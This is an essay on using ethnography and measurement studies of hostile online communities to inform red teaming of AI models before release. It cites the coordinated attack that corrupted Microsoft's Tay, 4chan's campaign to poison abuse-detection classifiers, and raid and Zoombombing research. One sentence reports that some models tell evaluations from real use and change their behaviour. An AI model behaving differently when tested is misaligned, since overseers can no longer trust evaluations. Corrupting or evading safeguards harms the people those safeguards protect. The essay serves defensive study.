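# Using field research on hostile online communities to red-team AI systems before release

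## Red teaming before release and what field research might add

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its developer's agreement, to find harms and weaknesses. The idea comes from the military, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for the home army and red pieces for the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted the practice in the 1980s. Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, it has become one of the main ways AI developers look for problems before releasing a model.

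Some of the trouble comes from hostile communities, which are online groups whose members harass people or get around a product's rules together and reward each other for it. Some of these groups carry out raids, which are loosely coordinated attacks on the people who use another service. Researchers study hostile communities mainly through ethnography and measurement studies. Ethnographers learn a group's practices, norms and meanings through long observation, participation or interviews. Measurement studies collect a community's posts in bulk and count or classify them. Together these methods make up field research, and it is an open question whether field research on hostile communities can improve red teaming.

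### How an exercise works

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who run or take part in red teaming and observed three public events. In most of the exercises they describe, an organizer gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, asks them to draw out behavior it should not show, and analyzes the results so that the developer can fix problems and test later models. Testers mostly work by writing a prompt, reading the reply and trying again. They may be employees, outside specialists, crowdworkers or members of the public, and developers also use other AI models to generate attacks automatically.

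Most of the practitioners wanted red teaming to happen late, after other assessments, once it is clear how and where the product will be used. One said her team does it only for major releases, because fully red teaming every small change would cost too much and slow down experiments. Testing before release matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because nobody can take them back once people have copied them.

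Majumdar and colleagues object, however, that AI companies red-team systems they have already built, whereas red teaming began as a way to challenge plans. They want red teams involved in seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement, and would have them ask in the first stage how adversaries might exploit the system. This favors field research, because developers can learn how a hostile community behaves before they have a finished model to attack, when they can still easily drop a risky feature.

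A red-teaming exercise produces logs of prompts and replies, often labelled by type of harm, and usually a summary figure such as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output the testers sought. A developer can respond by retraining the model, adding a filter, removing a feature, limiting access or delaying the release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. When it released Claude Fable 5 more widely that June, it had added classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an earlier model. Anthropic reported that its own staff and outsiders had red-teamed these safeguards, and it judged breaking them "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

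CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none. It describes the results as a snapshot under particular conditions, which people often mistake for a guarantee. Those conditions may matter more now than they used to, because some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

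### The threat model

Since nobody can test everything, a red team has to decide what to try. It does so with a threat model, a written account of who might attack or misuse a system, what they want, what they can do and whom it would hurt. Take an app that edits photographs on written instructions. CSET uses an image editor as an example too, and the harm it has in mind is synthetic intimate imagery, meaning AI-made sexual images of real people without their consent. A threat model for that harm might look like this:

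| Part | What the team writes down | Entry for the photo editor |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who might misuse the product | A member of an online group that trades humiliating pictures of women |
| Goal | What that person wants | To shame one particular woman and earn the group's approval |
| Ability | What that person knows and can do | No programming skill, but can follow advice from other members |
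| Access | What that person can reach | A free account and a photo from the woman's public profile |
| Victim | Whom the misuse would hurt | The woman in the photo, who has never opened the app |

The test depends on who the attacker and the victim are. Testers working separately can imitate a former partner acting alone fairly well, and a filter that stops nine attempts in ten may be enough to make him give up. In a group, the one member in ten who gets through tells the others how, so the same filter delays the group by only an afternoon. The average attack success rate would be the same in both cases. A team that thinks only about the app's customers could study their complaints for months and never hear from the woman in the photo.

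CSET compares equipping a red team to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it is worried about someone talking an employee into opening the door, it gives them personnel files instead. A team with the wrong tools may fail to get in, leading the bank to think its vault is safer than it is.

Red teaming before release depends largely on the developer's own predictions about how people will use and misuse the model. According to CSET's 2025 analysis, these predictions shape who joins the red team, which scenarios they try and what the developer does afterwards, and a gap in the predictions can lead to harms nobody anticipated. Field research is one possible source of better predictions.

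### Tay

The standard example of such a blind spot is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched on March 23, 2016, to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked with it. Microsoft had some reason for optimism, since its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had, by its own count, about 40 million users. With Tay, the company wanted to see whether a similar chatbot would work in a very different culture.

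Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, described the preparations two days later in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company had built in "a lot of filtering" and run extensive user studies with diverse groups. It had also stress-tested the bot in different settings to make chatting with it "a positive experience". Once the team felt comfortable with the results, it opened Tay to the public on Twitter, expecting the bot to improve by interacting with more people.

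Tay first parroted users, then generated racially and politically charged remarks of its own, eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported. According to Lee, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay" in its first 24 hours online. Microsoft deactivated the bot that same day, according to BBC's *Tay*. It had already tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

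Lee apologized that Friday. He wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had "made a critical oversight for this specific attack", and that it took full responsibility for not having foreseen it. Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Lee called the challenges "just as much social as they are technical" and doubted that any developer could foresee every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public.

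Tay is a single historical case. It shows that a large company can filter, consult users and stress-test a chatbot, but still miss what people will do as a group if the tests are designed to make conversation pleasant. It does not establish that field research would have saved the bot. Lee did not describe the vulnerability, identify the group or explain how its members coordinated, so readers cannot check whether an ethnographer would have seen the attack coming. He also spoke for the company at fault, and a "coordinated attack" reflects better on the company than carelessness would.

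Motherboard, an online technology magazine, gave a less kind explanation at the time. It said Microsoft seemed to have missed that Twitter was often a hub for abusive language, and had relied on its experience with XiaoIce, which never met that sort of abuse. If that is right, Microsoft could have learned about the problem from someone who used Twitter, without any fieldwork.

The attack on Tay also differed from a raid, which targets people. The group attacked a product and made it abusive toward whoever was reading, though some of the habits behind the attack may have been the same.

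### Whose idea of harm

Social scientists have taken Lee's remark about social challenges much further. They argue that the results of red teaming depend on whose values, labor and ideas of harm go into it.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse the sets of prompts that testers run against language models. They conclude that practitioners construct harmfulness, rather than discover it, when they choose the prompts, the categories and the measures of success. How practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. This could happen with harassment. A home address is useful to a delivery driver, but publishing it in a group that is hunting the person who lives there is doxxing, the release of someone's private details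 so that others can harass them. Testers could miss this harm if they use a list of single prompts, which would include the address but not the group.

Often no person judges the replies. In a survey of 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, CSET found that more than half of the evaluation tools used AI models to score replies, and none had explicit infrastructure for human scoring.

Red teaming requires value judgments wherever people disagree about what a model should do. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not leak private information, but people disagree about what is fair. "We cannot really define for other people what is safe," one industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues. Organizers of public red-teaming events let more people judge existing systems but give them no say in those still under development.

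Red teaming also has labor problems. Singh and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found crowdworkers using shortcuts to raise their completion rates and earnings. A worker would write one attack as a template and swap words in and out, with little thought for whether the attacks were useful. Confidentiality agreements also distort the results. Some contracted testers chose not to raise a safety issue with the company that had hired them because they wanted to remain free to write about it publicly. Testers who spend their days playing harassers face strains much like those of content moderators, and there is little research on how severe these strains are.

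This evidence comes from interviews, which are useful for finding where choices enter the process but poorly suited to measuring how much harm is missed because of them. Neither study counted missed harms. Still, the evidence makes a reasonable case for bringing in people who know the setting in which abuse happens.

The same evidence also gives reasons for caution about building tests around hostile communities. An industry practitioner disliked calling content safety testing "red teaming" because it "does cast our users as the adversary". Most users are not adversaries, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the usual picture of a threat, a malicious person trying to break the system, already draws attention away from harms such as stereotyping and the poor treatment of dialects. Knowing more about harassers will do little to address those harms. Not all practitioners want more outsiders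 involved, either. One expert on AI governance complained to Singh and colleagues about a lack of respect for skill in testing, and asked why anyone should trust results from people without it. The same objection would apply to someone who has spent years watching a harassment forum but has never tested a model.

### Three claims

The case for field research rests on three claims, and they can fail separately.

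Using field research for red teaming assumes, among other things, that hostile communities behave in regular ways. A red team needs to know how such groups usually choose targets, pass on methods and react when a service blocks them, but not which group will attack next month. If every attack were unique, even years of observation would give testers little to test.

The patterns that field research finds in hostile online communities may not carry over to AI products. Researchers who study raids study people attacking other people, whereas an AI system can be the target, the weapon or, as with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, something of both. New tools may also change how these communities behave. One person with an image generator could carry out a form of abuse that used to take many people, and knowledge of how the group divides up the work would then be out of date.

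The last claim is that testing built on this knowledge finds harms that other testing misses. This claim should matter most to a developer with a limited budget, and it is the hardest to establish. An accurate threat model is not enough, because ordinary testers might have found the same problems for less money. A fair test would compare how many distinct harms people with and without the knowledge find when they attack the same system for the same length of time. The evidence on each claim follows, beginning with how researchers study these communities and how reliable their findings are.

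## How hostile communities are studied and how far the findings can be trusted

Members of hostile communities hide their names, joke about their motives and sometimes lie, which makes them hard to study. Companies can draw on ethnography and measurement studies, and can also buy reports from threat intelligence firms that monitor these groups. A developer deciding what to test needs to know what each method is likely to miss.

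### What each method can show

The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman studied Anonymous, a loose collective of pranksters, hackers and activists that grew out of the message board 4chan. In *Gopher, Translator, and Trickster*, Coleman (2016) writes that she started the research in January 2008 and began full-time fieldwork in December 2010. She joined nearly a dozen chat channels and rarely logged off any of them for two years. University of Chicago Magazine reported that she spent eight hours or more a day there.

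The time Coleman spent with Anonymous let her see things she might not have known to ask about. In January 2011, as she recounts in *Our Weirdness Is Free*, she posted a Washington Post article about Anonymous in one of the channels. Members turned on the man it featured, who had told the reporter about his personal life although he had done little in recent operations. They called him into another channel, asked him to justify himself and banned him from the server. A count of bans would have shown that he was removed, but not that members were punishing him for seeking fame from other people's work. A red team could use this kind of finding because it needs to know what members reward and punish. However, Coleman had set off the quarrel herself by sharing the article.

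Whitney Phillips, a communications scholar, did similar work on trolls, people who provoke strangers for their own amusement. Her *Internet Troll Sub-Culture's Savage Spoofing of Mainstream Media* (2015) reports dozens of formal interviews and thousands of hours of observation. She studied only people who called themselves trolls, which gave her a clear group but left out anyone who did the same things without using that label.

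Interviews are better at showing how members justify their actions. *The View from the Other Side* (Jhaver, Chan and Bruckman, 2017) is a study of Kotaku in Action, a Reddit forum for GamerGate supporters. The GamerGate movement began in 2014 with a controversy around the game developer Zoe Quinn, whom people then harassed. Supporters say they are campaigning for ethics in games journalism and against censorship, while opponents have received death threats and had their private details published. The researchers interviewed 13 members, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each, and spent more than 100 hours on the forum.

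Many members thought critics were stretching the word "harassment". Some said that one person posting on one network could not be harassing anybody, since the target could block the account. Others thought that public figures should expect rough treatment, or that people who misbehave in public deserve to be called out. Jhaver and colleagues concluded that people judge hostile speech by how intense it is and whether they think it is justified. People call an intense attack public shaming if they think it is justified and harassment if they don't.

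Intensity also depends on how many messages arrive. In a dogpile, hundreds of people may each write to the same person, often privately, so no sender sees the other messages. Each message may be fairly mild, but the person receiving them feels threatened. Testers who score a model's replies one at a time would miss this combined effect.

Researchers can use counts to answer questions that members could not answer accurately even if they wanted to. Measurement studies often involve hand coding, in which people read a sample of the posts and sort them into categories. Ideally two people code the same posts separately, so that researchers can measure how often they disagree. Teams have collected posts in bulk from the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, from cybercrime forums and from forums that trade AI-made images.

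Jhaver and colleagues also analyzed a random sample of 1,000 submissions and the topic labels that members had chosen for them. Of the submissions that linked to other websites, 73.3% linked to YouTube, Twitter or Imgur, an image-hosting site. Very few linked to newspapers such as the New York Times. Members labelled 42 submissions as major findings about unethical press behavior, compared with 74 as humor and 67 as social justice. The study's 13 interviews could not have provided these proportions. The low count for press ethics does not prove that the interest in ethics was a pretense, because the forum had widened its focus after an argument among its members, who may also have discussed the press under other labels. But the links show that a team planning tests should look at videos and screenshots as well as text.

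Commercial threat intelligence can be faster than any of this, and a firm may watch closed channels that academics cannot enter. But clients can seldom inspect the raw posts or how the firm chose them, and a firm that sells warnings has a reason to make threats sound serious. Selling such knowledge can also be risky. In February 2011 Aaron Barr, the head of the security firm HBGary, claimed to have identified the top members of Anonymous. According to Coleman, members of the group broke into the company's servers, took 70,000 emails and wiped Barr's phone and tablet. They also found a document outlining how HBGary's federal subsidiary and other firms might discredit WikiLeaks by sending it fake documents, which would have mattered to any client relying on such a firm for a neutral account.

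### Where the findings can go wrong

Irony is a problem for every method. Coleman wrote in Limn that people in a single chatroom might joke about masturbation, debate a piracy bill and hurl accusations at each other within fifteen minutes. *Tits or GTFO*, a 2013 article on 4chan's /b/ board, treats the misogyny there largely as an ironic way of keeping out newcomers who seek attention. It interprets the insults as a sign of anxiety about losing an anonymous space more than of widespread prejudice. The article also maintains that misogyny is no more common on the board than other kinds of insult. Researchers could check that claim by hand-coding a sample of posts, but not by close reading.

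By 2019 Phillips saw a danger in knowing this humor too well. In a new paper, which Benton (2019) recommended to journalists, she looked for the origins of online hate beyond the obvious offenders. According to Nieman Lab, she argued that people familiar with trolling had assumed the swastikas in pro-Trump memes meant nothing, and so had failed to recognize real hate.

Members also perform for whoever is watching. Doerfler, Forte and colleagues (2021), in *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job*, interviewed a researcher who had found threats on 4chan addressed to the team studying it. The posters told the team, "We have written this for you." A program downloading the board would have counted those posts with all the others.

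Readers can check whether a study explains how it told jokes from threats and whether any of its evidence comes from outside the group. Jhaver and colleagues followed Phillips in treating what members told them as a performance, and reported it as the members' perspective rather than as fact. Researchers can also judge posts by what happens to the target. This suits product testing, because a woman whose address is circulating on a forum is in danger even if the person who posted it was joking. Sincerity matters more when researchers want to predict who will become violent.

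Anonymity makes it hard to know who the members are. Early news reports described Anonymous as mostly young white male hackers before anyone had identified any members. Many of those later arrested were neither young nor white. Readers should therefore ask where any figure for a group's age, sex or size came from. Researchers can check their guesses against court records, as Coleman did, or run surveys, though people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it.

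Researchers can also easily mistake the loudest people for the most active. The man featured in the Washington Post article, for example, had contributed little. A member told Coleman that the number of people in the group's chat rose from around 70 to more than 7,000 during the campaign in support of WikiLeaks in late 2010. Some of them joined the attack, but that number doesn't show how many only watched. Counting threats alone doesn't measure how often people act on them, so a careful study connects talk to action, for instance by checking whether abuse reached a target soon after someone called for it.

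Much of the planning happens where researchers cannot see it. 4chan has no official archive, and its threads soon disappear. The New Inquiry's *Naming Nameless* notes that Anonymous moved most of its organizing from 4chan to privately hosted chat channels, so even a complete copy of the public board would not have included it. After arrests in the summer of 2011, members retreated into more private channels. Even for Coleman, there was an "inaccessible underworld" where members planned acts that were sometimes illegal.

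She later confirmed many of her informants' statements using leaked chat logs and court documents, which is about the best solution researchers have to this problem. Her experience also shows its limits, since she learned from Fox News that Sabu, a prominent hacker she had met in person several times, had spent nine months secretly working for the FBI. Readers should compare the places a study covers with the places where members make decisions, and look for gaps in the dates it covers.

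The main difficulty with the Kotaku in Action interviews is that all 13 members denied harassing anyone. Jhaver and colleagues offer four explanations. People who harass others may not volunteer to talk to academics. In a group without leaders, members can disown anyone who behaves badly. Members may sincerely disagree about what counts as harassment, or they may be lying. The researchers thought the first three explanations were partly true and believed that their informants were mostly honest, though they suspected that "there are probably vipers in the nest".

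The researchers had some ways of checking what interviewees told them. Several interviewees were much ruder on Twitter than in their interviews. The researchers also inferred from the forum's rule against calls for dogpiling that it had had trouble with dogpiles before. But they could not estimate what share of members harassed people, because they had interviewed only 13 volunteers from a forum that had more than 88,000 subscribers by the end of 2017. The interviews can help a red team write a realistic justification for a persona (the description of an attacker that a tester acts out), but not estimate how common such attackers are.

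The researchers describe Kotaku in Action as one of the mildest GamerGate forums and say the members they interviewed were probably among its most moderate. More generally, the groups that let researchers in may be the ones developers have least reason to worry about.

Even an accurate study can go out of date. Jhaver and colleagues did their fieldwork in the first half of 2016, and early the next year the forum's moderators introduced a points system to decide which posts could stay. Phillips studied people who mocked the dead on Facebook memorial pages, but Motherboard reported that by the time her book came out, better tools on the platform had reduced that kind of abuse. Her study is therefore less useful as a guide to current attacks. The decline suggests that changing a product can discourage a hostile practice, though the people involved may also have moved elsewhere.

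The meanings of words also change. Phillips told Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that she now uses "troll" only for the early subculture, because people apply the word to anything from mild annoyance to serious abuse. Two studies of "trolling" may therefore be about quite different behavior. The date of the fieldwork matters more than the date of publication, and the surest way to address doubts about the fieldwork is to repeat it.

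### Harassment of researchers

Between August and December 2020, Doerfler and colleagues interviewed 17 academics, journalists, activists and others about harassment they had experienced because of their research or public work. They started with people they knew, asked for referrals, and searched news reports and websites that complain about researchers. They later recruited more junior people and conservatives because the first interviews included too few of them.

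They sorted the harassers by motive. Some feared exposure and wanted to stop the research, usually through private and persistent threats. Others had ideological objections to the work or the person doing it and tried to discredit them. A third kind joined in for fun or to impress others, and these attacks were usually public and often aimed at the researcher's sex or race. Many participants met more than one kind of harasser. Five had been harassed by research subjects who felt threatened by the work, and three said the FBI had warned them of threats to their lives.

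Harassment also affects what gets studied. One researcher decided not to work again with a team that had studied 4chan, even though their joint paper was among the researcher's most cited. Others waited for tenure before taking on risky subjects, or kept students out of such projects. Reviewers turned down one grant application partly because it had no plan for protecting graduate students. Published field research may therefore leave out some of the most dangerous communities because studying them was too risky.

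The study cannot show how common these experiences are, because the researchers chose people who had been harassed. They think that relatively few academics ever will be. The sample leaned toward senior people and may have missed students who had quit. The motives it reports are largely the victims' interpretations, although harassers often stated their reasons outright. All the researchers had experienced harassment, which may have helped them understand the accounts but also gave them a stake in the subject.

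They advise preparing before the abuse starts. They recommend that large institutions appoint someone to handle harassment, give clear legal support and offer mental health care to anyone working with toxic material, and that press offices learn to recognize hostile outlets. They also say senior researchers should discuss the risks frankly with students and let them decide, rather than quietly excluding them. Participants who had their institution's support were more optimistic and kept working on contentious subjects, but the researchers did not test any of these measures.

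An AI company that sends staff or contractors into hostile forums takes on the same duties. It has one advantage over a university because it can keep the researchers' names off the work, while a young academic needs a public record of research to get a job.

### Consent, quotation and publicity

Jhaver and colleagues asked openly for interviews, which made forum members suspicious. Someone warned the forum that the request was a trap by a researcher who opposed everything it stood for. In response, Bruckman invited members to question her in a public thread, which drew 262 comments, and many members then volunteered. Being open allowed people to refuse interviews and to correct mistakes, and the team later showed participants an early draft. But openness also attracted people who were eager to seem reasonable.

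The case for covert observation is that people behave more naturally when they do not know a researcher is present, and that announcing oneself to a violent group can be dangerous. Researchers also could not ask tens of thousands of pseudonymous users for permission. The case against it is that posting in public is not consent to take part in research, and the victims who appear in the posts have not consented either. A researcher who lies to get into a private group may also end up encouraging the abuse to stay in it.

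Many ethnographers end up somewhere in between. In a review of Phillips's book, *This is Why We Can't Have Nice Things*, Brabazon (2015) notes that Phillips had to "friend" trolls before she could observe them. Coleman was open about her research, but she played along with a member who boasted of manipulating reporters, and she was careful about what she told the press because she feared losing access. She took part by helping with media work so that she could avoid doing anything illegal. Red teams rarely need to go that far. They need to know how a group behaves, not who its members are, and that hardly justifies deceiving people to get into a private channel.

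Quoting people exactly raises a similar conflict, because readers can judge whether a remark was a joke but can also search for it and find who made it. Jhaver and colleagues used what they call light disguise, leaving out sensitive details while accepting that active members might still recognize one another. Doerfler and colleagues altered some quotations and had participants approve them, because exposing a victim could bring on more harassment. A red team can usually paraphrase, as long as someone keeps the originals where a reviewer can check them.

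Researchers also disagree about how much attention to give these groups. In *The House That Fox Built*, Phillips (2012) argues that early news coverage of 4chan's trolls helped create and sustain their subculture, as trolls and Fox News fed on each other's reactions. But she does not favor silence. After hackers defaced the actor Leslie Jones's website, she wrote to Motherboard that people could not ignore such an attack, yet commenting on it spread the abuse. In *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Phillips (2018) advises journalists on how to decide what is newsworthy and how to cover harassment campaigns.

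Coleman saw more good in publicity. Anonymous wanted attention and reporters wanted sources, so she gained access by helping both. She could also correct false stories, such as the belief that one mastermind ran the group. Her later efforts to publicize the cases of arrested members also did some good, but they made her an advocate for people she was studying, which is a reason to read her account with some caution.

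Publishing can also teach harassers what works. One interviewee in Doerfler and colleagues' study worried about giving "the bad guys feedback". The researchers replied that open discussion does more to solve the problem than to help attackers, as with reports of software flaws. This argument is easier to accept for a general pattern than for a method that people can copy. If an AI developer keeps its findings private, nobody outside the company can check whether they are right. It could instead publish the general pattern without the group's name, its slogans or the details needed to copy the method.

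### Judging a study before using it

Field research has already influenced at least one AI product. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, describe work with 39 moderators and members of 13 online communities for Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They asked moderators to walk them through real decisions and compared official rules with what people did. Jigsaw then built a prototype that lets moderators describe their rules in ordinary language and scores comments against them. These communities were not hostile, but their moderators were still wary of researchers connected with AI. The case shows that observation can help product teams decide what to build, but not that it helps them find harms.

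It helps when researchers are frank about what went wrong. Abidin and de Seta (2020), in *Private Messages from the Field*, introduce five digital ethnographers' accounts of their own failures and ethical dilemmas. A study with serious gaps can still give a red team ideas to try. Before using one to set priorities or drop a test, a developer should ask:

1. When did the fieldwork take place, and have the site, its rules or the available tools changed since then?
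2. Who agreed to take part, and does any evidence come from victims or from members who refused?
3. Could the researchers see where members planned things, or only where they talked about them afterwards?
4. Did they connect what people wrote to what people did?
5. How did they decide what was a joke, and would a second person reading the same posts have agreed?
6. Can someone outside the team or firm check the evidence without putting anyone at risk?
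7. What would testers do differently if the finding were true? If the answer is nothing, the study may be excellent, but it is no help with this decision.

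## How hostile communities organize, choose targets and escalate

Raids are useful for checking whether hostile communities follow regular patterns, because researchers have measured them on several services and the attackers often leave a written record of what they asked each other to do. Much of the evidence comes from 4chan and the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, with further studies of Twitter, Reddit and the livestreaming site Twitch.

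### A raid from call to aftermath

For *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues collected more than 8 million posts from /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, over two and a half months in the summer of 2016. They count filling a video's comments with abuse as a raid, but not flooding a server until it crashes.

A call to action on /pol/ was often just a link to the target, such as a YouTube video or a Twitter hashtag, and the words "you know what to do". Regulars needed no further explanation, and the vague wording was also safer because 4chan could ban people for openly calling for raids. Participants then used the thread to post screenshots of the target's reaction and share fake accounts for the harassment.

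4chan's design encourages this kind of behavior. Most people post without a name, and there are no likes or upvotes, so the only recognition anyone can get is a reply. Hine and colleagues suspect this pushes people toward inflammatory posts. Because threads soon disappear, and half of those on /pol/ drew seven posts or fewer, a call to action has to catch on quickly. Members often linked to saved copies of web pages they thought someone might delete, so a post may keep circulating after the target takes it down.

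*A First Look at Zoombombing* (Ling, Balcı and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into four stages: the call, coordination, delivery and harm. Zoombombing means joining an online meeting to disrupt it and harass the participants, and it became common when classes moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers searched Twitter and 4chan for links to ten meeting services between January and July 2020. They then read the posts to separate calls for an attack from ordinary invitations, which left 123 threads on 4chan and 95 tweets.

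Nearly all of these attacks were improvised. In 115 of the threads and 93 of the tweets, the meeting was already under way when the call to attack was posted. Most threads that led to an attack ended quickly, and half of all the threads were active for less than five minutes. When participants reported back, the attack had usually finished within 20 minutes. In 24 threads they complained of problems, such as the host locking the meeting or throwing them out. In 15 they described what had happened in the meeting, usually with delight.

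Of the 100 threads that opened with a call to attack, 46 got no reply. In another 20 threads, people openly refused to take part. Some thought the attack was unethical, and others objected that 4chan was not the caller's "personal army". Anyone who looks only at successful raids will therefore overestimate how easily a stranger can raise a mob. But silence in a thread doesn't prove that nobody joined, because people can follow a link without posting. The researchers also could not observe the meetings, so they could not measure the harm to teachers and students.

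### How timing gave raids away

Since raiders on /pol/ had reason to avoid openly calling for raids, Hine and colleagues looked for signs of raids in the timing of YouTube comments. They examined 19,568 YouTube videos that people had linked to in 10,809 threads. For each video, they measured time on a scale where 0 was when the link appeared and 1 was the last post in the thread. If the last post came two hours after the link, a YouTube comment posted one hour after the link would have a time of 0.5.

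The researchers then looked at comments from ten thread-lengths before the link to ten after it. For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the thread was active, compared with the roughly 5% expected if peaks were spread evenly across the whole period. This doesn't prove a raid, as the researchers acknowledge. A news story could send people to the video and the board at the same time.

Their stronger test compares the timing of posts in the thread with the timing of comments on the video. In effect, it subtracts the time of every post from the time of every comment and takes the most common difference as the lag. If people are moving back and forth between the thread and the video, the lag should be close to zero.

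Videos with more hateful comments during the thread tended to have a smaller lag. Videos whose comments were more hateful during the thread than before it were also more closely synchronized with the thread than the rest, by a statistically significant margin. Videos that shared many commenting YouTube accounts with another video tended to have a small lag too, which suggests that the same people were joining one raid after another.

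All of this is hard to explain as coincidence. But the researchers detected hate with a list of words, which cannot recognize sarcasm, and they do not claim to know whether any particular video was raided. They still conclude that almost all the videos that received hateful comments during a thread were probably connected to raids. A correlation alone does not support that conclusion, since a heated political video can attract hateful comments without 4chan's involvement.

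### Operation Google

On September 22, 2016, someone on /pol/ called for an attack on software that detects abusive comments. Google had announced a machine-learning tool of this kind, and Twitter had similar plans. The idea was to poison these systems by replacing racial slurs with the names of technology companies. A filter that learned to block those names would also block ordinary conversation about the companies.

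The board's members responded that day, using "google" at more than five times the normal rate, according to Hine and colleagues. The burst was over four days later, but members kept using the substitute words. They also used the original slurs about as often as before.

The operation had little visible effect outside 4chan. In the researchers' 1% sample of public tweets, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in five of about 3 million tweets on the busiest day. News coverage had suggested a much larger campaign. Counting hashtags would miss anyone who used the substitute words without them, but the gap between the count and the coverage is so wide that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

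The researchers did not test whether the campaign affected Google's software, so their study isn't evidence that the method worked. But it shows that a hostile community may target a new safeguard as soon as a company announces it. The attack on Microsoft's Tay took place only six months earlier, and in both cases people tried to corrupt a system through what they said in public.

### Whom raids hit

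In *You Know What to Do*, Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018) used the same YouTube data to study what makes a video a likely target. They picked out 428 videos that had received hateful comments at a high enough rate and with a lag of less than a day. They compared these with 789 videos that /pol/ users had linked to but apparently not raided, and with 14,444 popular videos from across YouTube.

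The raided videos were mostly about race, policing and politics. "Black", "police", "white", "gun" and "law" were among the leading words spoken in them, while "god", "fun", "movie" and "love" stood out in the others. Men appeared in 59% of the thumbnails for raided videos and 52% of the rest, a small difference. The data comes from the summer before a US presidential election, so the list of topics is a poor guide to what would attract a raid today. Raiders may well still prefer whatever people are currently fighting about.

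The researchers then trained software to predict, when someone uploads a video, whether it will be raided. Given a random raided video and a random unraided one, it would rank the raided one higher 94% of the time. But because raids are rare (only 85 of the nearly 15,000 test videos had been raided), most of its warnings were false alarms. The version that caught the most raids found 88% of them, but only about 3% of the videos it flagged were real targets. YouTube would have had to take precautions with roughly 16% of all videos. The researchers argue that this is still much less work than watching everything, and that a platform could start with something mild, such as warning the uploader.

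The software did less well with videos already posted on 4chan. It found 69% of the raided ones, and about a third of its warnings were correct. That is roughly twice the rate expected from picking at random, since 16% of the videos in that test had been raided. The researchers left out borderline cases, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice, but they believe the small number of examples held the software back. A video's subject helps explain why it gets noticed, but much of why some noticed videos are then raided remains unexplained.

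Almost all of the software's success came from a video's title, description, tags and other metadata. The spoken words added little, and the thumbnails almost nothing. This is consistent with raiders choosing targets quickly, from what they can see without watching.

Zoombombers usually had help getting into meetings. Ling and colleagues concluded that insiders, people with legitimate access to the meeting, had made 86 of the 123 calls for attacks on 4chan and 78 of the 95 on Twitter. Many of these insiders were students. Online classes were the target in 91 of the 4chan threads and 56 of the tweets.

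The figure for 4chan is more reliable than the one for Twitter. In 58 of the 4chan threads, the caller wrote something like "my teacher" or "our class". Only 19 tweets had such language. The researchers also counted a password as a sign of an insider, and 64 tweets included one, but an outsider could have copied a link containing the password from elsewhere.

Even so, the finding changes which safeguards make sense. A password doesn't help if a student shares it, and calls for attacks that included passwords became more common later in the period, after Zoom had added passwords to stop these attacks. Screening people in a waiting room helps more, but some insiders told strangers how to pass as classmates. The researchers recommend giving each participant a personal link that admits only one person. A team that assumed every attacker was an outsider guessing meeting numbers would have worked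 on the wrong problem.

In the summer of 2021, attackers began carrying out hate raids on Twitch, flooding streamers' chatrooms with hateful messages, often from automated accounts. Han, Seering and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Raids on Twitch*, collected nearly 245 million messages from 9,664 popular channels over two weeks that September and found 60 raids on 57 channels. Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 automated accounts, and most raids lasted less than 16 seconds.

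Anti-Black racism appeared in 59 of the 60 raids, but only about a tenth of the raided streamers were Black. The attackers mostly sent everyone the same prepared abuse, which the researchers call "canned hate". But the researchers also found signs that attackers chose targets using Twitch's tags, the labels that help viewers find streams. LGBTQIA+ tags appeared on 13.5% of the raided channels and 2.4% of the others, and Black and African American tags appeared on 9.6% and 0.2%. The percentages for raided channels are rough because each represents fewer than ten channels. When the researchers judged streamers' race from their video, they found no significant difference in race between the raided channels and a random sample.

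In interviews, seven Black or LGBTQ+ streamers described far more personal attacks. One said attackers stayed for about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour stream. Another had to involve the police and find a lawyer after threats against her children, and people kept sending her screenshots of an address that attackers had posted to frighten her.

These accounts and the counts can both be accurate, because the two methods covered different people. The researchers left out channels averaging fewer than 100 viewers to respect the privacy of small communities, but nearly 99% of streams in May 2021 had fewer than 50 viewers. They also sought interviewees in the groups most visibly under attack. Twitch probably had both indiscriminate raids on popular channels and sustained campaigns against particular people. A team with only the message logs would have planned for 16 seconds of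 abuse and missed the sustained campaigns.

Some groups have no consistent political target. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reports that Kiwi Farms members have ridiculed transgender streamers, troubled teenagers and the right-wing politician Marjorie Taylor Greene. The magazine describes the members as deeply reactionary, but says they torment people as much to satisfy a need for easy targets as to advance any political project.

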